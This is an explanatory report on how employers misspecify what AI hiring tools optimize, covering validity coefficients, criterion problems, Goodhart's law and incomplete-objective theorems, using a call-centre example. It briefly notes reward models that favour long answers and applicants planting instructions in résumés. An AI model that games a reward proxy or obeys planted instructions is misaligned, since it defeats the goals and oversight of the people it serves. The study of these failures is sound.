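# When non-expert operators misspecify what a deployed AI system should optimize: evidence from hiring tools

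## Who decides what a screening tool looks for, and how selection science checks it

An AI screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before an employer decides whom to interview. Some tools compare a résumé with a job description. Others score a questionnaire, a recorded video interview or a short computer game, and newer ones use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess an application. Employers typically buy these tools from outside companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) puts the number of commercial AI products for human resources at more than 250.

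Employers often decide what a screening tool looks for. A hiring manager ticks a filter, changes a weight, supplies records of past staff or types an instruction in plain language. If that input poorly reflects what the manager wants, the software can work as its builders intended and still send the wrong people to interview. AI safety researchers call the general problem objective misspecification.

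Personnel selection psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, took up a closely related problem much earlier: whether a test given to applicants predicts how well they later do the job. In a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) described more than a century of work with employers on such tests. Psychologists in the field also count interviews and work samples as tests, and they have compared scores with absenteeism and accidents as well as job performance.

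### Vendors and operators

The vendor is the company that builds the tool. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs it, here usually an employer, a recruiter or a hiring manager. The operator's goal is what it wants from the people it hires, whether or not anyone has written it down. The operator-set objective is what the operator tells the tool to look for.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviews the websites of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments and shows how much they leave to their customers. Fifteen offered assessments adapted to the client, and eight built them from data on the client's own past and current employees. The vendors generally let clients choose which outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or length of stay. Some vendors worked without employee data. They used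 their own analysis of the role, or the client's knowledge of it, to choose the relevant competencies from a fixed list, then combined an applicant's scores on those competencies into one "fit" score. The review dates from April 2019 and covers only what vendors chose to publish, so it is a poor guide to the details of today's products.

The division of labour has carried over to tools built on language models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) sets out a reference design for a résumé screener in which the employer specifies the qualifications required for the job, the rules for how an assessment of those qualifications affects an applicant's progress, and who may change the rules or grant exceptions. The language model interprets each applicant's evidence against the requirements and rules but is not permitted to change them. This is a sensible protection against applicants who plant instructions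 in a résumé, but it also means the model applies a badly chosen requirement unchanged.

The operator of a hiring tool may be several people. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) draws on interviews with two recruiters and a software developer about one recruitment firm's process. A client describes a vacancy to the recruiters, who write a job description and technical requirements. An AI matching tool then ranks the candidates in the firm's database against those requirements, and a recruiter reviews the list. The goal therefore passes from the client, who knows what the work is like, to the recruiters, who choose the words the tool will match. Three interviews cannot show how common this arrangement is.

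### A call-centre example

In an invented example, the manager of a call centre wants to hire people who will serve callers well and stay in the job. The screening tool has a field for minimum experience, a switch for employment gaps and a box for desired qualities. The manager enters three years, no gaps and "enthusiasm".

Each setting has a plausible rationale. Experienced agents may need less training, a gap might suggest someone who leaves jobs, and callers probably prefer a voice that sounds interested. But each setting is a proxy, a measurable thing used in place of the goal, and the manager has not checked whether any of the three predicts good service or long stays in this call centre. Suppose an applicant has two years' experience, was excellent with angry callers, and then took a year off to care for a parent. The tool rejects this applicant for both too little experience and the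 gap. If the applicant would have served callers well and stayed, the operator-set objective is misspecified. An objective counts as misspecified here only if it differs from the goal in a way that changes who gets selected.

"Non-expert" here refers to the manager's training in measurement. The manager may well know better than the vendor or any psychologist which calls go wrong, what a good agent does in the first ten seconds, and why people resign in March. But the manager has probably never learned how to test whether a fact about an applicant predicts any of these things. SIOP says many of its more than 10,000 members have rigorous training in developing and validating selection procedures. Few people who fill in a tool's settings page will have that training.

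### Predictors, criteria and the validity coefficient

A predictor is any information about an applicant that an employer uses to decide whom to hire, such as an AI score. A criterion is the later outcome someone uses to check the predictor. The call-centre manager could use callers' ratings as a criterion, or how many months an employee stays before resigning. Neither is the goal itself, and a criterion can leave out part of the goal (criterion deficiency) or reflect things unrelated to it (criterion contamination).

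The usual way to compare the two is with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures move together. At 1 they rise together in a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Psychologists call the correlation between a predictor and a criterion a validity coefficient, written *r*. Five invented agents are enough to show the arithmetic, but far too few to support a conclusion.

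| Agent | Years' experience when hired | Average caller rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

With *x* for experience and *y* for rating, the formula is

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

Both means are 3. Multiplying each agent's distance from the mean in experience by their distance from the mean in rating gives 0, 2, 0, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The squared distances add up to 10 in each column, so the denominator is also 10, and *r* is 0.5. Experience does predict ratings in this small group, but a three-year minimum would still have turned away agent A, whom callers rated 3, and let in agent D, whom they rated 2.

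Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, uses hypothetical sets of 1,000 people to show what validity coefficients of different sizes mean for hiring. Everyone has a test score and a performance score between 0 and 50, and a performance score above 25 counts as success. The example assumes the employer hired people without regard to the test, which almost never happens.

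| Validity coefficient | Success in the top band of test scores | Success in the bottom band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 79% | 14% |
| 0.19 | 67% | 41% |

In the set with a coefficient of 0.52, 55 percent of people hired without regard to the test would succeed. The test is clearly worth having, though about a fifth of its highest scorers fail. In the set with a coefficient of 0.19, the top and bottom score bands have similar success rates, but an employer who looked only at high scorers who did well could easily believe the test was working.

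A single coefficient can also hide where a predictor works across the range of scores. Allred gives two sets of data that share a coefficient of 0.65. In the first, everybody in the top four score bands succeeds, while low scorers' performance ranges from poor to excellent. In the second, low scorers perform poorly fairly reliably, while high scorers' performance varies a great deal. An employer that interviews only the top-ranked applicants would want the test that produced the first set, but could not tell the two tests apart by the coefficient. A plot of scores against performance would show the difference.

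### Three kinds of evidence

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for a stated purpose, so it must be judged separately for each use. There may be good evidence for using a typing test to choose typists but none for using it to choose their supervisors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008), US employers could rely on content, criterion-related or construct validity studies.

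Content evidence shows that a measure samples the work itself. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a coding exercise for programmers, and the equivalent for a call centre would be a mock call with an upset customer. The evidence consists of a job analysis, which is a systematic study of what the job involves and requires, and an argument that the exercise covers an important part of the job. An employer can assemble this without waiting for performance figures, which makes it attractive to small firms. It is poorly suited to supporting "three years' experience", because time listed on a résumé is not a sample of what an agent does on the phone. Even a realistic mock call is little help in predicting whether the person will still be there in a year.

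Criterion-related evidence is the correlation described above. An employer can score applicants, hire, wait, and compare the scores with later performance, or it can save time by scoring current staff whose performance is already on record. Both methods need decent performance records, and Raghavan and colleagues point out that many companies do not keep them. The employer also has no performance records for the people it turned away, so it cannot see how they would have done. If the call-centre manager looks only at agents hired under the three-year rule, there are none with two years' experience to compare them with.

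Construct evidence concerns a characteristic that nobody can observe directly, such as leadership, grit or the manager's "enthusiasm". Someone has to define the characteristic, show that the score measures it, and show that the job requires it. If a tool rates enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter, the rating should agree with other measures of enthusiasm and should not mainly measure how well people write. This is difficult even for specialists, because different tests of the same trait do not correlate perfectly. As Raghavan and colleagues note, an algorithmic score for a trait may therefore have no objective benchmark to meet.

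### Validation as one chain of inferences

John Binning and Gerald Barrett argued in 1989, in *Validity of personnel decisions*, that these three types of validity, which textbooks had long presented as alternatives for an employer to choose from, all serve a single argument. An employer needs to know whether a score is related to performance on the job. Nobody can check that directly, because no recorded number captures performance in full, so the employer has to support the link indirectly. It can show that the score correlates with a criterion and that the criterion represents performance. It can also show that the score measures some characteristic and argue that performance depends on it. Each of these routes needs both steps, and evidence for one step, however strong, gives no support without the other. The third route is to show that the measure samples the work directly.

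Morgeson and Campion (2000), in *Accuracy in job analysis*, applied the same reasoning to the earlier step of working out what a job requires. They separate three inferences: that a list of tasks represents the real activities of the job, that a list of knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics represents the capabilities behind good work, and that people need those characteristics to do those tasks. Confidence in the third depends on the first two. They also give reasons to expect that inferring what a person must be like is harder than describing what a person does, and that abilities and traits are harder to infer than knowledge and skills, which are more closely tied to visible behaviour. On this account, the call-centre manager can describe calls much more reliably than they can infer that the job requires "enthusiasm". Training does not remove the difficulty, because jobs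 change and people partly construct them by how they describe them, so there may be no "true" description to match. Morgeson and Campion therefore ask for evidence for each inference.

With the operator's goal added at one end and the hiring decision at the other, the chain has six links.

| Link | What has to hold | In the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to job | The description of the work covers what the operator wants from the people hired | "Serving callers well" includes solving the problem as well as being pleasant |
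| Job to requirement | The work needs the characteristic sought | Agents need enthusiasm to serve callers well |
| Requirement to score | The setting or score measures that characteristic | A lively cover letter indicates enthusiasm |
| Score to criterion | People with higher scores do better on the recorded outcome | Higher scorers get better caller ratings |
| Criterion to goal | The recorded outcome represents the goal | Ratings reflect the agent's service and not the length of the queue |
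| Score to decision | Using the score in this way selects better people than the alternative would | Rejecting everyone under three years beats reading the applications |

Evidence for one link is easily mistaken for evidence for another, especially when the evidence is a vendor's accuracy figure. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, object to the single "AI match score" because it can mean different things: whether a person meets the stated requirements, is likely to reply to a recruiter, or should be recommended for an interview. They add that better results on a company's private logs are evidence about the task in those logs and do not prove better hiring or job performance. For example, a tool might identify applicants with three years' experience almost without error. That would be good evidence for the link from requirement to score, but it would not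 show whether the call centre should require three years' experience.

### When the customer sets the objective

In AI safety, objective misspecification means that the objective someone gives a system differs from what that person wants, so the system does well by the stated objective but badly by the intended one. Hiring is prone to this because it is hard to specify what makes a good candidate. Raghavan and colleagues imagine a practitioner whose client wants the "best" candidates. The practitioner must turn "best" into something measurable, and chooses among sales, retention and cultural fit, often according to which data the client has. They doubt that anyone could define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on it.

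Discussions of misspecified objectives usually assume a developer who writes the objective, trains the system, watches what it does and tries again. Employers who buy a hiring tool have less access. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, they choose the vendor and the configuration but cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms, and they often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation. Vendors control the design but see little of how their tools perform at each customer's site. A vendor may therefore never learn what the employer wants, and the employer cannot see how the tool works. Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could audit the whole system. That stronger claim remains open, because their paper is about bias and draws on published literature and regulations, without measurements from inside firms. The division of knowledge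 they describe seems well founded, and it matters just as much when an objective is wrong for everybody.

The split also weakens testing before release. A vendor can use a thousand résumés to confirm that its software applies an experience filter correctly, but it cannot test objectives that its customers have not yet written, and each customer may write a new one for every vacancy.

Employers wrote bad requirements long before they had software. Defenders of the tools fairly make a version of this point, and Raghavan and colleagues accept that subjective evaluations and skewed records of past hiring affect ordinary recruitment at least as much. The customer also knows the goal first-hand, unlike a distant developer, and can change the settings in a minute. But a filter removes the recruiter's discretion. A recruiter reading paper applications could notice someone who had two good years and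 a year of caring for a parent, and call them anyway. The filter rejects every such applicant, and unless the manager looks through the rejections, nothing in the results gives a reason to change it.

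## How a stand-in measure parts from the goal it stands for

The call-centre manager could check a requirement against records of how the agents hired under it turned out, but any such record is only a stand-in for the goal. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding an adequate record the criterion problem. It affects every validity coefficient, including the one a vendor reports for an AI tool.

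### The criterion problem

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike defined the "ultimate criterion" as "the complete final goal of a particular type of ...". The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on measuring the job performance of US military personnel, uses the idea to remind readers that any practical measure only approximates the goal. For a call centre, the ultimate criterion would include every call an agent handles, the agent's effect on colleagues and how long the agent stays, but the manager will probably have only star ratings and a leaving date.

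During the Second World War, the US armed forces needed thousands of new pilots and judged their selection tests by how well the scores predicted who would finish flight training. The National Research Council recounts that the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into training without any aptitude requirement. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 percent in the highest. To study combat performance, Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name men they would gladly fly with and men they would not want to fly with, and compared the answers with test scores. None of the tests predicted the nominations to any marked degree, and the Army's combat study had the same result.

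Some of this gap may come from how the studies were done. Only men who had passed selection and training reached combat, so their scores varied less, which lowers correlations. Pilots may also have nominated their friends. Even so, nobody could have learned from the training results whether the tests identified good combat pilots.

Jenkins complained in 1946 that psychologists had published hundreds of articles on predictors since 1920 but almost nothing on the outcomes they were meant to predict. In *The Criterion Problem*, however, Austin and Villanova (1992) observe that most, and perhaps all, of the field's pioneers addressed the issue. Both accounts can be right, because psychologists could raise the problem much more easily than they could collect better records.

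Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, gives one reason this problem persists. An employer can check a predictor against a criterion, but generally has no higher standard for checking the criterion itself. Even people who do the same job struggle to agree on what good performance is. Researchers and their clients have therefore tended to use whatever measure was available. The psychologist Rains Wallace said they concentrated on criteria that are "predictable rather than appropriate".

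### Deficiency and contamination

Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified the faults of criteria in 1950. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text, adapts their list of four:

- **Criterion deficiency:** part of the goal is missing, as length of stay is from caller ratings.
- **Criterion contamination:** something unrelated gets in, such as the length of the queue before the agent picked up.
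- **Scale unit bias:** equal steps on the scale do not represent equal differences in performance. The step from one star to two may mean far more than the step from four to five.
- **Criterion distortion:** someone combines the right elements with the wrong weights.

A single criterion often has several of these faults. The National Research Council gives the example of grades from military training courses, which come largely from written tests. The grades may depend more on verbal ability than the job does, and they may not measure skill in handling equipment.

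A test score can also influence the performance rating used to check the test. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee had a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions, so the rating may partly repeat the test score. The same problem arises when an employer shows managers a new hire's AI score before they write the first performance review, and the tool will appear more accurate than it is.

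Brogden and Taylor also worked out that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictor, and deficiency is most serious when the missing part of the goal correlates with it. If queue length has nothing to do with a tool's scores, it adds noise to the ratings and makes the tool look weaker than it is. If the tool favours people who will work when queues are short, the same contamination makes a useless tool look good.

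### The same validation result for a good tool and a useless one

A small model shows how far this can go. Let *S* be the quality of an agent's service, *T* the length of the agent's stay, and *C* the luck of working shifts with short queues. All three are independent of one another and standardised, which means that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager wants good service and long stays in equal measure, but the company records caller ratings, which reflect service and queues:

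Goal: Y = (S + T) / √2

Recorded criterion: M = (S + C) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviations of *Y* and *M* at 1. The criterion is deficient because it omits *T*, and contaminated because it includes *C*. *M* and *Y* each have two equal parts and share one of them, so their correlation is 0.50.

Now suppose a vendor reports that its tool's score, *X*, correlates 0.40 with caller ratings. For standardised variables, the correlation with a sum comes from adding the correlations with its parts:

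corr(X, M) = [corr(X, S) + corr(X, C)] / √2

corr(X, Y) = [corr(X, S) + corr(X, T)] / √2

If the tool works only by detecting good service, its correlation with *S* must be 0.40 × √2, or about 0.566. Putting that into the second equation gives a correlation of 0.40 with the goal. But the tool might not detect good service at all, and might instead give higher scores to applicants who are free on weekday mornings, when few callers are waiting. Its correlation with *C* would then be 0.566 and its correlation with ratings would still be 0.40, but its correlation with the goal would be zero.

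| What the tool's score picks up | With S | With T | With C | With ratings, M | With the goal, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 0.566 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mostly quiet shifts, with a little service | 0.141 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Quiet shifts | 0 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Good service from people who soon leave | 0.566 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

A larger validation study would estimate the 0.40 correlation more precisely, but it would not help the manager tell the four tools apart, because all of them would still produce that correlation. In general, when a score correlates 0.40 with a criterion that correlates 0.50 with the goal, the score's correlation with the goal can lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.99. To narrow that range, the manager needs other information, such as each agent's shifts and length of stay.

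The assumption that *S* and *T* are independent may be too pessimistic. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, point out that parts of job performance correlate positively, and that raters' habit of scoring a person similarly on everything does not fully explain this. Length of stay is not quite the same kind of thing as performance, but if it correlated 0.30 with service, the tool that detects service would correlate 0.46 with the goal instead of 0.40. The tool that detects quiet shifts would still have zero correlation with the goal.

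Scheduling is an invented example of contamination, but likability is one more familiar to psychologists. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, note that it can raise both an applicant's interview score and the same person's later performance ratings, which increases the correlation between them. They also warn that AI tools risk "black-box empiricism", in which nobody can see what characteristic a score reflects. An employer using such a tool could not tell which row of the table it belongs in.

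### How much selection gains

A tool's validity coefficient, *r*, is the correlation between its scores and the goal, and it can be used to calculate the expected improvement in the people hired. The calculation assumes that scores and the goal both follow bell curves and that the average value of the goal rises in a straight line with the score. If each is measured in standard deviations from its average, applicants who score *x* have an average goal value of *rx*. With a coefficient of 0.40, for example, applicants who score two standard deviations above average will average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the goal.

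If the employer takes everyone above a cut-off, the average goal value of the people chosen is *r* multiplied by their average score. That average score depends only on how selective the employer is:

Average Y among those chosen = r × φ(c) / α

α is the fraction of applicants chosen, *c* is the cut-off score that leaves that fraction above it, and φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at *c*. For the top 10 percent, *c* is 1.282 and their average score is 1.755. For the top 1 percent, *c* is 2.326 and their average is 2.665.

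| Correlation with the goal | Gain from taking the top 10% | Gain from taking the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.27 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the goal. With a coefficient of 0.40, the average hire from the top 10 percent matches someone at about the 76th percentile of all applicants, compared with about the 57th for a coefficient of 0.10. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), citing Brogden (1949), state that a selection method's practical value in money is directly proportional to its validity coefficient.

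In the call centre, all four tools would raise average caller ratings by 0.70 standard deviations if the manager selected the top 10 percent, and by 1.07 if the manager selected the top 1 percent. A manager who watched only the ratings would conclude that the tool worked and that a higher cut-off worked better, even with the tool that detects quiet shifts.

Under these assumptions, raising the cut-off raises the average score of the people chosen. Their average goal value also rises if *r* is positive, and stays the same if *r* is zero. The returns diminish, so being ten times as selective increases the gain by only about half.

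"No harm" here means no worse than choosing applicants at random. An employer that replaces a useful interview with a tool that has a coefficient of zero still loses something, and so do the applicants it rejects for no reason. In 1964 Wallace told his fellow psychologists that they had convinced clients, and even themselves, that selection techniques were at worst neutral, and he thought they should at least have to show that this was true.

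### When stricter selection makes things worse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form, that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. AI researchers cite both versions as Goodhart's law. Neither is true of every measure. The tool that detects good service keeps working however high the manager sets the cut-off, so it is more useful to ask what would have to change for it to stop working.

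*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, summarises four mechanisms by which a proxy diverges from its goal, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall players who are not very good. The formula already includes this shortfall, since an applicant two standard deviations above average on the score is only 0.8 standard deviations above average on the goal. The employer still gains from using the score, but less than the scores suggest.

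When a tool's scores correlate negatively with the goal, raising the cut-off makes the average hire worse. A tool that finds charming agents who soon leave, for example, may have a correlation of −0.10 with the goal. Such correlations do occur. The National Research Council describes early attempts to link intelligence tests to executive success, in which Walter Bingham and a colleague reported a negative correlation.

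Extremal Goodhart concerns relations that hold for most people but fail at the extremes. Suppose experience helps agents up to a point, after which they tend to get bored and leave. Let the average goal value for a score of *x* be 0.40*x* − 0.15(*x*² − 1). The overall correlation is still 0.40, but the average goal value rises only until scores reach about 1.3 standard deviations above average, then falls. The top 10 percent average 0.36 on the goal, the top 1 percent 0.14, and the top one in a thousand −0.21, which is worse than choosing at random. Screening software makes it easy to be this selective, because the employer can rank several thousand applicants for one vacancy at little extra cost. A plot of scores against performance might reveal the decline at high scores, but only if the employer had hired enough people at both ends of the scale.

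Selection can also fail because of occasional very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an independent error. Even with bell-shaped errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, though very slowly. For a tool with an overall correlation of 0.40, it is 0.18 within the top 10 percent and 0.13 within the top 1 percent. The ranking among top scorers is therefore a weak guide to the goal, although they are still better on average than everyone else.

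The result changes if the error has a thick tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter. The correlation among top scorers can then become negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case most like a hiring cut-off, in which someone accepts everything above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently thicker tail, the average goal value of accepted items falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and thin-tailed, that average keeps rising without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit. So even with thick tails, extreme selection loses the tool's benefit but does no worse than choosing at random.

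As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. A correlation of 0.99 gives a minimum of about 14 percent, and selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hiring measures are far less accurate. The highest average correlation that Hough and Oswald quote for any method is 0.42. If errors in hiring scores typically had thick tails, strict selection would rarely be worthwhile.

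Most hiring tools probably do not make enormous scoring errors, because a score from 0 to 100 cannot be wrong by a huge amount. Kwa and colleagues say that limiting a measure's range prevents the failure they describe. The risk is greater for counts with no natural maximum, such as the number of matching keywords in a résumé.

Both sets of proofs assume that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems false in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, even when errors average zero at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and distinguishes different strengths of the effect. The practical question is whether the people a tool overrates most are also the people an employer would least want to hire.

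### People who respond to the measure

The remaining mechanisms involve changes in behaviour. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Suppose lively cover letters come mostly from people who enjoy talking to strangers. A manager who chooses the writers of lively letters may do well, because most of them already have that trait, but telling all applicants to write lively letters will not make any of them better on the phone.

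*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. A reward model is software that scores another AI system's answers during training. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and the system trained on those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the proxy deliberately. If applicants learn that a tool rewards certain phrases, they will use them. Suppose this doubles the variance of the scores, and that applicants' willingness to do it is unrelated to how good they would be as agents. The coefficient of 0.40 falls to 0.28, and strict selection still helps. The tool becomes harmful only if the people who manipulate it most are sufficiently bad at the job. In this example, a correlation of −0.40 between manipulation and the goal would make the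 tool no better than random selection, and a stronger negative correlation would make it worse than random.

Management writers described the underlying behaviour long before AI researchers did. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, or pretend to, and often little else. If the call centre pays bonuses for high caller ratings but hopes for solved problems, agents have a reason to be charming and to transfer the difficult calls.

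Kerr's argument is about people an organisation already rewards, but it also matters for choosing among applicants if the vendor validated its hiring tool against employees' performance ratings. Once ratings affect pay, they may no longer measure what they measured during validation. Gottfredson calls this susceptibility to compromise, and cites a finding that scores on the same performance measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is collected for research and the other for staff appraisal. A validation study that used ratings with no consequences is therefore weak evidence about a workplace where ratings determine bonuses.

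### Objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective for long enough leaves people arbitrarily badly off. Every objective an operator sets for a hiring tool is incomplete, so the result applies to hiring if those conditions hold there.

Their model describes the world by *L* attributes, such as the quality of a service or the well-being of a community. A person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*). The machine then keeps changing the world to increase that objective as far as it can.

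Their first theorem shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result is disastrous. First, for any level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum. The person's utility then ends at or below *u*, however low *u* is and whichever attributes the objective mentions.

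Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

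A tool that picks from a fixed pool of applicants does not meet these conditions. Both proofs rely on trading a little of one quality for more of another, but the tool cannot make an applicant less patient and more experienced. It can only choose among the combinations of qualities that applicants already have, and one that would score slightly higher may not be in the pool. The outcome also cannot become arbitrarily bad, because the worst possible hire is the worst applicant. Finally, the tool stops once it has ranked everyone, whereas the machine in the model continues indefinitely.

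Another of their results, closer to ordinary hiring, is that any increase in the objective is an increase in utility if the machine cannot affect the omitted attributes and the objective values the other attributes correctly. Choosing one applicant over another does change the omitted attributes, since applicants differ in many ways. But if those attributes are unrelated to the score, their average among the people chosen stays the same. This is why the tool that detects good service helps the call centre even though it ignores length of stay.

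Good service and length of stay can still trade off within a pool of applicants. Someone who is excellent with callers and likely to stay for years may already have a better-paid job elsewhere. Among people who apply at the wage on offer, those who give the best service may therefore be the most likely to leave, even if service and length of stay are unrelated in the general population. A tool that selects for service alone would then pick people who stay for somewhat less time, on average, each time its cut-off was raised. The loss would be limited, but checking the tool against caller ratings would not reveal it.

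Over many rounds of hiring, the applicant pool changes. Applicants have limited time to prepare, so if they learn what a tool rewards, they can spend more time on that and less on anything else. Managers can cause the same shift among existing staff by setting targets. Both cases are much closer to the model, although an employer can still dismiss people or change the objective before outcomes become arbitrarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the objective can guarantee improvement if the person includes the attributes that currently matter most and the world changes slowly enough between updates. The call-centre manager can change the tool's settings for every vacancy, but needs a record of the omitted qualities to know which settings to change.

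## The settings through which employers tell a tool what to look for

Employers can often set knock-out questions, filters, lists of qualifications, weights and cut-offs, and choose the stage of hiring at which the tool is used. Some tools also take instructions in ordinary language or learn from records of past staff.

Recruiters often make these choices themselves. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia between March 2022 and March 2023, including 18 recruiters, 13 of whom had used AI hiring systems. Most of the recruiters said they were responsible for setting many of their system's parameters. Sheard found participants through her own contacts and LinkedIn, so the interviews can't show how common this is. She asked them how their systems worked and how they used them, but did not test whether they could check that a setting predicts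 performance.

*Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring managers and technical or psychological specialists all take part in configuring the models that produce "fit" scores, so the person choosing the settings does not always work alone or without expert help. Some employers had also switched off functions their managers did not need, according to the chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination*. However, employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more careful than most, and the ICO looked at their processes without following what happened to applicants.

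### Knock-out questions and hard filters

A knock-out question has a yes-or-no answer, and the tool rejects anyone who gives the wrong one. The ICO's *Key findings* describes employers using these "kill questions" at the start of an application to ask about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. A hard filter applies the same kind of rule to information in a résumé or online profile. The tool rejects an applicant who fails either one, however strong the rest of the application is.

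This suits a legal requirement, because an employer cannot hire someone who has no right to work in the country, but it suits a preference much less well. One recruiter told Sheard that some hiring managers wanted to see only applicants with a grade point average of 95 or above, and that nobody then looked at the others. Another recruiter, at a small agency, wrote her own screening questions and told the system which answers were good or bad. She knew of nothing on the job sites she used that would stop a recruiter from entering a discriminatory question.

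Keyword filters can also miss suitable applicants who use different words. An applicant who writes "dealt with complaints" may be the person a call centre wants, but a search for the phrase "customer service" will miss them. Sometimes the operator has not chosen the filter. Sheard cites a 2021 investigation that found LinkedIn automatically filtered out applicants whose profile gave a different country from the job's, without the recruiters' knowledge. This default setting would have excluded someone who was about to move, even if the employer was happy to hire them.

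*Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. More than 90 percent of the employers used recruitment software to make a first cut or ranking of candidates. For high-skill jobs, 88 percent said their process screened out qualified candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94 percent said the same for middle-skill jobs.

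Those percentages are shares of employers, so an employer that loses one good applicant a year could count the same as one that loses hundreds. The executives also used their own judgement of who was qualified, and nobody could check how the rejected applicants would have performed. Still, executives have little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in their own hiring. The survey is good evidence that many employers know their filters reject people they would have wanted, but it doesn't show how many such people they reject.

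Fuller and colleagues also estimate that the United States has more than 27 million "hidden workers", people who could work, or work more, but whom employers overlook. This is not a count of people rejected by software. In their breakdown, 63 percent had part-time work and could or would like to work full time, 33 percent were not looking for a job, and only 4 percent were long-term unemployed and still searching.

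They report that companies that had deliberately hired hidden workers rated them above their colleagues on six measures, including productivity, quality of work and attendance. If these ratings are accurate, filters that reject people for an employment gap may be excluding good workers. But the companies had picked these workers from a larger group, and managers who championed such a programme might rate its recruits generously.

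### Required and preferred qualifications

Many job descriptions separate required qualifications from preferred ones. A tool can reject applicants who lack a required qualification and give extra points for preferred ones. Managers may add requirements freely because each looks reasonable, but together they can exclude many good applicants. Suppose 80 percent of the people who would make good call-centre agents meet any one requirement, and that meeting one is independent of meeting another. Three requirements then leave 51 percent of the good agents, and five leave 33 percent. Qualifications tend to go together in practice, so the losses would usually be smaller, but a manager who considers each requirement separately would not see the combined loss.

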